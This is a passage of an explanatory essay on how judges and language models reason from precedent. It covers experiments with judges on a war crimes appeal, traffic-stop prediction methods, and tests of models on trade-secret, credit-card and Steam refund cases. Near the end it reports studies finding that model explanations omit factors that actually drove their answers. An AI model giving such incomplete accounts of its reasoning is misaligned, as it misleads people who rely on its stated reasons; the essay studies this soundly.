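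Counting can also overstate the support for a ruling. If one trial court makes a doubtful ruling and nine others copy it without much thought, a judge who counts will find ten decisions in its favor. Canavotto leaves open how to compare the two sides when each has some decisions that are better than some of the other's, and whether a decision that contradicts no precedent is always better than one that contradicts a few.

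### Two hundred and one traffic stops

Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray (2025), in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, tested methods of this kind on 201 American cases about whether police had reasonable suspicion of drug crime when they kept a driver at the roadside. Each case is represented as a list of facts that can only help the prosecution, such as nervous behavior or a refusal to consent to a search. Courts found suspicion in about 62 percent of the cases.

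Some decisions in the record are inconsistent. Courts found suspicion in some cases where the only listed fact was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs, but found no suspicion in others where that fact was listed along with further suspicious facts.

The researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the cases and predicted their outcomes from the rest. One method made a prediction only when every applicable precedent agreed. A second counted precedents and followed the majority. A third weighted each precedent by how often courts had reached the same result in other cases to which it applied, and dropped precedents that others made redundant. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give both outcomes equal importance. For the last column, the researchers assigned every case without a prediction the more common outcome, a finding of suspicion.

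| Method | Cases answered | Score on answered cases | Score on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only if all agree | 68.7% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
| Count precedents | 82.9% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Weight precedents | 85.9% | 0.783 | 0.754 |

A standard machine-learning method that always gave an answer scored 0.740. With about forty hidden cases in each round, the differences in the last column are too small to show that one method is better. The first two columns are more informative. In nearly a third of the cases, the judge would have had either no applicable precedent or precedents on both sides. The methods that answered more often scored lower on the cases they answered.

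Weighting sometimes corrected a misleading count. The facts in one case included that the driver was nervous, refused consent and gave suspicious answers. Two precedents supported a finding of suspicion and one opposed it, so the count favored the prosecution. The weighted method dropped one of the two as redundant and rated the other less reliable than the opposing precedent. It correctly predicted that the court would find no suspicion.

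Two people who run this program on the same cases will get practically the same answers. But the weights measure how often other courts went the same way, so a well-reasoned decision that most courts ignored would get a low weight. That is sensible for a lawyer predicting what the next court will do, but less useful to a judge deciding what she ought to do, since most courts may have been wrong.

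Some of the contradictions may also come from how the researchers described the cases. Their list of factors does not separate strong signs of drugs from weak ones, but they point out that strong signs, such as a powerful smell of marijuana, tended to appear in cases the prosecution won, and weaker signs, such as syringes, in cases it lost. A judge who found suspicion because a car smelled strongly of marijuana may not have disagreed with one who found none because a car merely contained syringes.

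## Do precedents constrain the people who apply them?

The traffic-stop study shows that courts often reach the result their precedents support, but it cannot show why. A judge may find the smell of marijuana suspicious because she is following precedent, or because she would have thought so anyway. To tell which, researchers have to give judges the same dispute with different precedents and see whether the results differ.

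### A general on appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) did this with 31 US federal judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. The judges imagined they were hearing an appeal at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. They read the documents on iPads and had about 50 minutes to decide and write brief reasons.

The defendant was a general who had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an allied force in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. A trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the force's crimes. Both sides agreed that he had supported its war effort in general and had not directed his help at the crimes. The judges had to decide only whether the law required help to be directed at the crimes for a conviction.

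Each judge received one of two earlier decisions by the tribunal's Appeals Chamber. In *Šainović* the majority had said that aiding and abetting does not require "specific direction", which supported the conviction. In *Vasiljević* the chamber had described an aider as someone whose acts are specifically directed at a crime, which supported an acquittal. The researchers also varied who the general was and what he did later, though his later life had no bearing on his guilt. Half the judges read about Vuković, a Serb who went on to lead a nationalist party. The others read about Horvat, a Croat who joined a reconciliation commission and whose lawyers expressed his deep regret.

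The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld one man's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Spamann and Klöhn calculated that a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned what sort of man the defendant was.

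This is an excellent example of Alexander's view that calling a steamer an inn only states a result reached on other grounds. But the researchers had deliberately chosen weak precedents, and the briefs in Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* gave the judges grounds for setting either one aside. The defense pointed out that the officer in *Šainović* had helped his own army and had been at the scene, whereas the general had helped a separate army from far away. The prosecution said that the remark in *Vasiljević* came from a passage about something else.

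Both arguments are acceptable by the standards that theorists of precedent propose. Distance and a separate chain of command strengthen the case against convicting the general, so they pass Lamond's test for a distinction. And if the remark in *Vasiljević* was *obiter*, it bound nobody. The judges could therefore depart from either precedent without disobeying it and decide either way, but the law gave them no reason to favor the likeable general more often.

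The sample was also small. If 12 of 16 judges had upheld the conviction with one precedent and 8 of 15 with the other, the gap would be 22 points, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 27 percent of the time. An experiment this small can detect a precedent's effect if it determines the outcome in nearly every case, but could easily miss an effect on only a few judges.

### A precedent nobody could distinguish

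The general's case was a slightly altered version of a real one. In 2013 the Appeals Chamber acquitted Momčilo Perišić, Yugoslavia's highest-ranking general for much of the Bosnian war, because he had not specifically directed his help at the crimes. For a second experiment, the researchers changed the names in that judgment, making Perišić a Bosnian officer called Bešić, and used it as a third precedent. Its facts were so similar that a judge who wanted to uphold the general's conviction could not distinguish *Bešić* and had to disagree with it.

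In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave the case to 48 judges in Zhejiang province. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions, except for a small set of official Guiding Cases, and most Chinese judges say in surveys that precedent plays little part in their work. Eighteen of the 21 judges given *Šainović* upheld the conviction, as did 14 of the 17 given *Vasiljević*, but only 4 of the 10 given *Bešić*. Differences this large among the three groups would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time.

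Only 14 of the 48 Chinese judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons, and six of those refused to follow it, yet the precedent probably did affect the Chinese judges. The American judges wrote about a precedent that had no detectable effect on them. Someone who read only the written reasons would have misjudged the precedent's influence on both groups.

Ten judges are too few to support much by themselves. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, combined the American and Chinese results with new ones from Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and India, for a total of 299 judges. Their 2020 working paper, *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gives these comparisons:

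| Groups compared | Difference in convictions upheld | Probability of such a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Šainović* and *Bešić* | 6 points | 16% |
| *Šainović* and *Vasiljević* | 5 points | 19% |
| Unsympathetic and sympathetic general | 9 points | 6% |

None of the differences is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The results for sentencing were clearer. The instructions explained the task with an example of 10, 25 or 40 years in prison, and judges who saw a higher number tended to give longer sentences.

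The United States and India both officially treat precedent as binding, but their judges did not appear more responsive to it than the other judges. The American judges upheld the conviction more often when given the precedent that favored the general than when given the one against him. Every Indian judge who received *Bešić* upheld the conviction, though the tribunal in that case had acquitted a man on the same facts.

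The phrase "No Precedent Effects" in the published article's title is stronger than the data allow. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.7 to 4.0. If three quarters of the judges who received *Bešić* upheld the conviction, the rate among those who received *Šainović* could be anywhere from about 68 to 92 percent. The precedent is therefore unlikely to have determined most judges' decisions, but it could still have changed the decision of one judge in six.

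The Chinese result may have been a fluke. The researchers used *Bešić* in six countries, and even if precedent had no effect in any of them, the chance of at least one result as striking as China's would be about 11 percent.

The effect of sympathy has not held up well either. It fell from 45 points among the first American judges to nine points across the seven countries. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, then gave 61 federal judges a domestic case about a car accident and varied the law, whether it was a precise rule or a looser standard, and which party was sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions and no evidence that sympathy did. It is not clear what did influence the judges in that case.

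### One case and a body of law

In each of these war crimes experiments, a judge received one earlier decision by the court she was supposed to be sitting on. A trial judge who ignores a higher court can expect to be reversed, but nobody could reverse these judges. Spamann and colleagues accept that precedent clearly does settle many real cases. Their example is *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), in which the US Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to same-sex marriage. American courts have followed it since, including courts that had previously ruled the other way. But *Obergefell* itself cited more than a hundred earlier decisions, none directly on point, and the researchers suspect that precedents cited in this way have little influence on the result.

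The experiments also kept the rest of the law the same for everyone. All the judges read a statute that made aiding and abetting a crime, a trial judgment that applied it, and briefs that reduced the appeal to a single question, which earlier decisions had done much to shape. Replacing one precedent with another therefore shows how much that precedent mattered given everything else the judges had read, but not how they would have decided with no case law at all. Even if the replacement had little effect, precedents as a whole could still constrain judges.

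### Is the internet a newspaper or a telephone?

The judge in *Adams* had analogies on both sides. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) studied how students at the University of California, Los Angeles, handled that situation.

The students first rated a series of unrelated statements from −5 to 5, including that the internet is like a newspaper and that it is like a telephone system. A few minutes later they read about a libel suit. An investor named Smith had posted a pessimistic message about a software company, Quest, on an electronic bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, the company went bankrupt, and it sued Smith. Each side made six arguments. Quest compared the internet to a newspaper, which must obey libel law, and Smith compared it to a telephone system, which does not. The students gave a verdict and then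 rated the arguments again.

In the main analysis, 26 students decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, and three quarters of them chose one of the two highest levels of confidence. Before reading the case, both groups found both analogies mildly plausible, and students who liked one were slightly more likely to like the other (a correlation of 0.28). Afterwards, Quest's supporters accepted the newspaper analogy and rejected the telephone one, Smith's supporters did the reverse, and the correlation fell to −0.65. Their views on the other arguments also shifted toward the side they supported, even on the unrelated question of whether Smith had acted out of spite.

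Holyoak and Simon concluded that people come to prefer one analogy while they are making up their minds, and not only afterwards to justify the verdict. They told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding. While waiting, these students said which way they were leaning and then rated the arguments. Among those who kept to their leaning, the ratings had already moved about as far as they ever would. This counts against the simplest version of the sceptical claim that the students chose a winner and then adopted the matching analogy. But the students had stated a leaning just before rating the arguments, so some may already have been defending it. Six of the 30 later changed sides, which suggests that at least some had not yet committed themselves.

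Holyoak and Simon explain the shift with a network in which each argument and each verdict is a point. An argument strengthens the verdict it supports and weakens the opposing argument, and the verdict strengthens or weakens the arguments in return. These adjustments repeat until the network stops changing. In their simulation, the imaginary student began with weak, mixed opinions, the strongest being a dislike of regulating speech on the internet. After 50 rounds, the student was firmly on Smith's side and accepted all six of his arguments, including the telephone analogy.

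Something similar happened with the real students in this experiment. The only initial rating that predicted their verdict was how far they agreed that the law should regulate communication on the internet. Students who later decided for Quest rated that statement 1.96 on average, and those who decided for Smith rated it −1.09. This resembles Posner's account of *Adams*, in which the policy decides the case and the analogy follows. In the network, however, influence runs both ways, so a student who found the telephone comparison compelling could come to favor Smith because of it.

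In another experiment, 64 students read that Smith was either an honest critic of companies or a man with a history of harming them. Quest won 78 percent of the verdicts against the bad Smith and 28 percent against the good one. Although Smith's character is irrelevant to whether the internet resembles a newspaper, the ratings of the analogies moved in the predicted direction, but the final gap could have been chance (12 percent). Simon and colleagues (2004) later wrote that the manipulation had shifted all the other inferences, which fits the overall pattern but overstates the evidence about the analogies.

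The same students then decided a second dispute, about staff bonuses at an internet company, in which the two sides again compared the company to a newspaper or a telephone company. Students who had preferred the newspaper analogy the first time tended to prefer it again. Of those who had decided for Quest, 72 percent now chose the side with the newspaper analogy, compared with 44 percent of those who had decided for Smith, but this difference could also have been due to chance. When asked to recall their original ratings, the students remembered them as closer to their final views than the ratings had been. A judge who says she found an analogy convincing from the start may be honestly mistaken.

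Read, Snow and Simon (2003) reported in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning* that the same process plays an important role in social reasoning. The main limitation for law is that Holyoak and Simon designed their lawsuit to be evenly balanced, and neither analogy came from a court with authority over the students. Their results show what people do when the arguments leave them free to decide either way, but not how often that happens in real cases.

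### When a case is moderately similar

Braman and Nelson (2007), in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?*, proposed that political attitudes affect decisions by changing how similar a precedent seems to the new case. On their account, people see a precedent as more similar when they like its outcome. They expected this bias to be greatest when the cases are moderately similar. They ran one experiment with undergraduates and another with both undergraduates and law students, using mock newspaper coverage of discrimination disputes.

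If they are right, a person who wants steamboat companies to pay will see little difference between a stateroom and a room at an inn. But even she won't think that an inn case settles a dispute about the price of coal, and a person who sides with the companies will find it hard to deny that one robbed stateroom is like another. Political views would then matter most in cases like *Adams*, where the resemblance is partial. The Chinese results fit this account, since the precedent with matching facts had an effect that the weaker ones did not, but the Indian results do not fit it.

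A judge who follows a precedent she likes may really see the two cases as alike, or she may be using the similarity as an excuse. Her verdict cannot show which, but similarity ratings can help, because a participant who is asked only how alike two cases seem has less reason to pretend. However, the participant's rating has no consequences for her, whereas a judge who declares two cases alike may be held to that comparison when the next litigant cites it.

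### Disputes that never reach a judge

The disputes that courts decide are not a fair sample of all disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people tend to settle when they agree about who would win. Many studies of real courts find that judges' votes follow their politics, but because they examine only the disputes that courts decide, they may understate the force of precedent.

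Suppose a passenger sues a steamboat company for $1,600 and a trial would cost each side $200. If a clear precedent leads both to put the passenger's chance of winning at 90 percent, he expects to gain $1,240 from a trial ($1,440 less his costs), and the company expects to lose $1,640 ($1,440 plus its costs). Any settlement between those figures is better for both. Now suppose the precedents conflict. The passenger thinks his chance is 80 percent, and the company thinks it is 40 percent. He won't accept less than $1,080, and the company won't offer more than $840, so they go to court.

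In this example, the dispute reaches a judge only because the precedents failed to settle it. Appealed cases are an even more selective sample, because the loser has to think another attempt is worth paying for. If precedents settled nine disputes out of ten, a researcher who studied only published appeals might see none of those nine.

Experiments partly avoid this problem because the researchers, not the parties, decide which precedent a judge receives. But researchers still have to choose a dispute, and Spamann and Klöhn chose a very hard one. The acquittal of Perišić was controversial, and another panel of the same Appeals Chamber rejected its reasoning at length in *Šainović*. The researchers edited *Šainović* so that participants would not learn of this rejection. Since the tribunal's own judges disagreed on the law, it is less surprising that one precedent did not settle the matter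 for a federal judge who had 50 minutes to consider it.

### Training and public reasons

Defenders of legal reasoning say that judges differ from students rating arguments for course credit. Schauer and Spellman hold that training shapes which similarities a lawyer sees, so an expert should be harder to mislead. The best evidence for this comes from *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* (Kahan and colleagues, 2016), which compared 253 sitting judges with 800 members of the public. The judges were as divided as the public about climate change and legalizing marijuana. The researchers then asked both groups to interpret statutes in invented disputes.

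*Those Ugly Debt Per Job Numbers*, from Tipping the Scales, describes a problem used in a study by Kahan and colleagues, in which a police officer told a family planning center that a job applicant belonged to an activist group. Some participants read that the center performed abortions and the applicant belonged to a pro-life group, and others read the reverse. The public's answers followed their cultural outlook, but the judges' did not. Lawyers did almost as well as judges, while law students were nearly as biased as the public. Kahan and colleagues concluded that legal training and experience protect people from this bias, but only when they are making legal decisions.

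This is good evidence that judges with opposed politics can agree on what a legal text requires. It doesn't show that precedents produce the agreement, because the problems concerned statutes and the researchers were testing for the influence of politics.

Experience looks less beneficial in the war crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the case to 91 students at elite American law schools and compared them with the 31 judges. The students followed the precedent rather than their sympathies, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found that the language model GPT-4o decided as the students did. Experienced judges may be better at recognizing when they are free to set a precedent aside, whereas students may apply whatever case they are given. That would explain why the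 precedent had so little effect on the judges, but not why the general's character influenced them so much.

Defenders also point to the duty to publish reasons. A judge who has to explain her decision in public knows that the losing party will look for mistakes, that a higher court may reverse her, and that lawyers will quote her words in later cases. The judges in the war crimes experiments wrote their reasons anonymously, and no litigant would ever rely on them. The experiments therefore suggest that writing reasons privately is not enough to make a judge follow a precedent, but they do not test whether publishing them is enough.

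*A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) provides some of the scarce evidence from working courts. Law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases. Judges then cited those cases more often, and the articles influenced the wording of their opinions. Published reasons therefore depend partly on which precedents are easy to find. The increase in citations does not show whether any of the articles changed who won a case, and the reasons American judges gave in the war crimes case suggest that we should not assume that any did.

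## Can language models tell which distinctions matter?

Each judge in the war crimes experiments decided one appeal. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, can decide the same dispute hundreds of times while researchers change one fact or precedent at a time. This lets researchers test separately whether the model finds the differences between two cases, whether it recognizes the important ones, and whether those differences affect its answer.

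### Two companies and their former employees

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested the first two abilities with rules from CATO, Aleven's program for teaching students to argue from cases. In their example, Company B sued a former employee for taking its trade secrets and lost because it had no security measures. Company A is now suing one of its former employees. Company A also had no security measures, and it had waived confidentiality, but its employee knew that the information was confidential.

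The first task is to list the distinctions. A difference counts as a distinction only if it weakens the new case for the side that won the precedent. The employee's knowledge counts because it helps Company A, and Company B had no such evidence. The waiver does not count because it gives the new employee an even better defense than the employee in the precedent had.

The second task is to work out how lawyers could use a distinction. The model receives a diagram that connects each factor to broader concerns, and those concerns to legal issues. The employee's knowledge shows that he had notice of confidentiality, which helps to show a confidential relationship. Two rules then apply:

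- One lawyer can emphasize a distinction if it supports a point on which the other case offers that side no support.
- The opposing lawyer can downplay it if the other case offers that side different support for one of the same points.

A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasize it and the opponent cannot downplay it. Company B had no evidence in its favor, so the employee's knowledge is a significant distinction.

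Sometimes both rules apply. In one test item, the defendant had won the precedent, but in the new case the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's. An identical product suggests copying, and nothing in the precedent did. But it also suggests that the defendant got the information improperly, and so did the invasive techniques used by the defendant in the precedent. The new defendant's lawyer can therefore downplay the difference by describing both cases more generally, much as a lawyer could extend the snail ruling by calling ginger beer an article for human use. The model gpt-oss-120b missed this connection and classified the difference as significant.

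Some links in the diagram are weak. A factor with only a weak link to a point doesn't count if the same case contains a factor for the other side with a strong link to that point.

The third task is to name every significant distinction between two cases. Each task had 253 items. The researchers generated pairs of artificial cases with four factors each, and a program computed the correct answers from the rules. All six models scored 100 percent on the first task, and the table gives their scores on the others. All but the last model listed are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

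| Model | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 30% | 0% |

The very low scores in the last column may partly reflect strict scoring, since a model got no credit for an item if it missed one significant distinction or included one that was not significant. If the models judged each distinction independently and as accurately as in the second task, Qwen3 with reasoning would get every distinction right 38 percent of the time on an item with four, such as the one about the identical product. That is close to its actual score. GPT-5 would do so 72 percent of the time. Even with eight distinctions, the most that two four-factor cases can produce, GPT-5 would score 52 percent, more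 than twice its actual score. Strict scoring could therefore explain most of Qwen3's drop, but not GPT-5's unless the third task contained harder distinctions, which is possible because the researchers tailored the items to each task.

The scores on the second task are also hard to interpret. The published prompt contains only the question of whether a distinction is significant, but the paper describes scoring emphasis and downplaying separately. A model that guessed would score higher on the single question than on the pair.

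Zhang and colleagues argue that longer reasoning often fails to help, on the grounds that models tended to write more when they were wrong. In the second task, GPT-5 used 45 percent more text on wrong answers than on right ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did the opposite, and a difficult item could cause both a long answer and a mistake. Comparing Qwen3 with and without reasoning is more informative, and reasoning helped it a great deal.

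All these models date from 2025. Newer ones are much better at problems with explicit rules and checkable answers, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can apply someone else's account of which differences matter. The diagram comes from experts, and under the rules it matters only whether a side has any support on a point, not how much, so a padlock counts the same as a guarded vault.

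A lawyer also has to find the factors in a story before comparing them. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect each of CATO's 26 factors from the internal activity of three small models. The models processed short passages, such as one about a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. Given one passage with a factor and one without, the classifiers scored the passage with the factor higher at least 99.8 percent of the time for every factor. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did almost as well, so the models' activity may reflect little more than familiar wording. The experiment also doesn't show that a model uses these factors when it decides a case.

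### Credit card applications with opposite outcomes

Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, tested models on conflicting past decisions about credit cards. In their example, a bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited credit history and too little income, but also a long and stable job. A third applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank.

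The researchers used a formal rule to determine the correct answer. A past case is relevant only if the new applicant has every factor in it, and a relevant case with more factors can override one with fewer. The second case is irrelevant because it includes a long and stable job, which the new applicant does not have, so the bank must reject her.

The researchers compared two methods. In one, a model read ten past cases and the new case together and gave an answer. In the other, a model examined each past case separately and an ordinary program combined the results. The second method did better only when the new applicant had many factors. The researchers concluded that models can reason from cases with few factors but have more trouble as the number of factors grows.

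However, Horty's reason model would give a different answer in the example. The applicant's good relationship with the bank is a new factor in her favor, so the bank could distinguish the first rejection and approve her. A language model that did this would get no credit, although a common law judge might see nothing wrong with its answer. Such a test measures agreement with one theory of precedent, and theorists disagree about which is right.

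### Do models follow the precedents they receive?

GPT-4o followed the precedent in the war crimes case and ignored the general's character, as the law students had done. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) tried to make it decide more like an experienced judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another version, by telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

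In a later paper, "Silicon Formalism", Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The question was which jurisdiction's law applied and, as in the original experiment, either a precise rule or a looser standard governed it. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 got the law right every time. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes.

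Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledged that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion the standard gives her. GPT-5's perfect score is therefore more impressive under the rule than under the standard. The score is good evidence that a model can apply stated law without being distracted, but little evidence of whether it can tell a good distinction from a bad one.

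Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, seem to contradict the first of these studies. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The participants read short disputes in which applying a legal rule was in tension with doing justice in the particular case. People balanced the two, while models told to follow the law largely ignored justice and models told to do justice disregarded the law. Supplying precedents affected the people but had little effect on the models. Requiring the models to give reasons also had little effect.

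Both studies tested GPT-4o, so a difference between models cannot explain the results. The precedents probably played different roles. In the war crimes appeal, the parties disagreed only about what the law required, and the precedent was the main authority on that question, so changing it came close to changing the law. In Katz and Zamir's disputes, a model told to follow the law could already find an answer in the rule. If it applied the rule nearly every time, a precedent that agreed with the rule could hardly make it do so more often, and one that favored an exception had to outweigh a plain instruction. A person torn between the rule and a fair result has more reason to consult earlier decisions.

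Under this explanation, the findings are compatible because both fit a model that follows whichever legal instruction is clearest. To confirm this, researchers would have to vary the clarity of the rule and the direction of the precedent in the same experiment.

The two studies differ on whether instructions can make a model less rigid. Posner and Saran's prompts failed to make GPT-4o less formalist, which is only weak evidence for their summary's claim that its formalism is deeply embedded in its architecture. Katz and Zamir made their models somewhat less formalist by asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, though the models remained far more rigid than people.

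Legal materials can also change a model's predictions of a court's decisions. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) asked seven models how the European Court of Human Rights would decide 13 cases about freedom of assembly. In some versions, the models also received passages from the Court's guide to its case law, or a map of its doctrines with illustrative precedents. These additions brought the models' results and reasons closer to the Court's. But the materials mixed general doctrine with precedents, so the precedents themselves may have contributed little to the improvement.

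### Changing three lines in a refund request

A customer buys a game on Steam, an online store, because it advertises a mode for playing with friends. An update then removes that mode. He asks for a refund nine days after buying the game, having played for three hours. Steam guarantees a refund to customers who ask within 14 days of purchase and have played for less than two hours, and it decides other requests at its discretion.

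Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave this request to the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash along with three past cases. The cases were nearly identical to the request, except that one customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes, another had lost his right to a refund through a ban, and the third had owned the game for 200 days and played for 120 hours. When the records showed that the store had denied all three, DeepSeek refused the new refund in all six tries. When the researchers changed the three recorded decisions to approvals, it granted the refund in all six.

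This was one of 65 borderline requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones. For each request, the researchers wrote three similar past cases that deserved approval under the policy and three that deserved denial. They recorded all three decisions in a set as approvals or as denials, or left the decisions out. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request. Without any past cases, it approved 55 percent of the requests.

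| Recorded decisions | Past cases deserved approval | Past cases deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44% | 74% |
| Not shown | 33% | 59% |
| Denied | 6% | 29% |

The top and bottom rows look like a fortiori reasoning. If the store refused people with stronger requests, it should refuse this customer too, and DeepSeek approved only 6 percent of such requests. If the store refunded people with weaker requests, it should refund him, and DeepSeek approved 74 percent. A court bound by the altered Steam decisions would have to order the refund, because one of them gave a refund to someone who had played for 120 hours. But the researchers told the model to decide by the written policy, and at least two of the approvals in the altered decisions plainly violated it, so a careful clerk might have treated them as mistakes.

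In the middle row, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 percentage points lower when the past cases were strong than when they were weak. A fortiori reasoning does not explain this, because the past cases had no recorded decisions to follow. Perhaps three hours of play looks like a lot next to three past cases in which the customer played for less than two.

This would be sensible if the comparison drew attention to differences that mattered under the policy. To test this, three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone and agreed on an answer for each. If DeepSeek were responding only to differences that mattered, strong past cases should have lowered approval mainly for the requests these people denied. But approval fell by about 25 points for the requests they approved and by 23 points for those they denied. With so few requests, the true difference between these effects could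 be as large as 25 points in either direction. Still, strong past cases clearly made DeepSeek refuse some requests that the three people thought it should grant, which is the most direct evidence here of a model giving weight to the wrong differences.

DeepSeek was better at limiting the influence of past decisions. Changing the recorded decisions moved approval by 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Strong cases in this less similar group still lowered approval by 22 points compared with weak ones. DeepSeek thus gave a decision less authority over a less similar request, as a court would, but still judged the request by comparing it with the other cases.

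The researchers also used these less similar cases with requests that were not close calls. Changing the recorded decisions made almost no difference to requests that DeepSeek always denied when given no past cases, but moved those it sometimes approved by 13 points. This supports the suggested explanation of Katz and Zamir's results, since precedents had more influence when the model did not already have a firm answer.

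Two other recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, also followed recorded decisions, with effects of about 31 points each on a set of invented policies. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced its effect on those policies from 55 points to 38. A wrongly recorded decision can therefore lead to further wrong decisions. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each past case afresh before showing it. This seemed to remove most of the distortion from false records, but the checking model made its own mistakes, and the experiment missed its target for reducing the overall shift.

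### Giving the same answer twice

Katz and Zamir found that models varied much less than people in their decisions. But models can be inconsistent on harder questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 disputes from real cases, each with competing legal arguments, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win. Each model sometimes gave different answers to the identical question, even with settings meant to remove as much randomness as possible. A small variation can change the answer when the arguments are nearly balanced, but consistency is easier when a rule clearly favors one side.

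Models that each answer consistently can still disagree with each other. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable offer if she can fully compensate the other party. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time.

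A model that refused every refund would be perfectly consistent but would never distinguish one case from another, so consistency alone doesn't show good judgment about precedents. In *AI and the Law*, Katz proposes evaluating AI decisions for sensitivity as well as consistency, accuracy, bias and persuasiveness. When applying precedent, a sensitive model would change its answer if an important fact changed but not if a trivial one did.

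### Is the stated difference the real one?

A model that distinguishes a precedent usually gives a plausible reason. Posner said in a 2026 lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". His doubt has some support from several studies cited in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), in which models' explanations often left out factors that had influenced their answers.

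Explanations of moral choices raise similar doubts. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations of six dilemmas on a scale of stages of moral reasoning. The average score ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for one about a runaway trolley. Two explanations at the same stage can rely on quite different facts, so this narrow range is not enough to support the paper's inference that the models were not adapting their reasoning to the problem. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) compares what the explanations claim. In one scenario about funding a children's hospital wing, a model treated a trade-off that sacrificed adults as certain in its answer to one prompt and as only possible in its answer to another. If the first answer depended on that certainty, it is hard to see how the second could have.

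Researchers can test a stated distinction by removing the difference and seeing whether the answer changes. If a model cites three hours of play as its reason for denying a refund, they can change the three hours to one. But this test can wrongly reject an accurate explanation when two reasons are each sufficient. Suppose a banned customer wants a refund for in-game currency, and the model cites the ban. Without the ban, it would still deny the request because the policy excludes in-game currency. Researchers would also have to make the purchase refundable to tell whether the ban mattered.

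Yao and colleagues' Steam example shows how an explanation can be partly right. When DeepSeek granted the refund, it wrote that the loss of the advertised mode was a valid ground for a discretionary refund, "as in similar past cases". The past cases did change its decision, so mentioning them was accurate. But the store had removed the mode in every version of the request, including the six that DeepSeek denied. The denied and approved versions differed only in the decision recorded on three old cases.

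## What would it take for decided cases to bind an AI model?

Past decisions can influence a model, as DeepSeek's answers to the refund requests showed. But a judge has to follow or distinguish a precedent that covers her case, and the losing party can appeal if she does either badly. Several groups have proposed using decided cases to guide AI models, and each has needed a way to tell which old cases are relevant to a new request.

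### Advice for a mobile game company

In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues proposed building a collection of judgments about how a chatbot should answer difficult requests. They began with legal advice and gathered 33 starting cases, many from a Reddit forum where people ask legal questions. In one, the owner of a company that makes free mobile games says the company runs advertisements and sells its users' data, and asks what its legal strategy should be.

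In August 2023, 20 legal experts met online in six small groups to discuss which kinds of answer would be appropriate. The options were a warning that the request may violate the chatbot's content policy, advice to see a professional, general information, a specific answer that cites laws, and a follow-up question. The experts also named the facts that affected their choice, and the researchers called these facts dimensions. For the game company, they included where it operates, whether any players are minors, and whether its advertisers collect data too.

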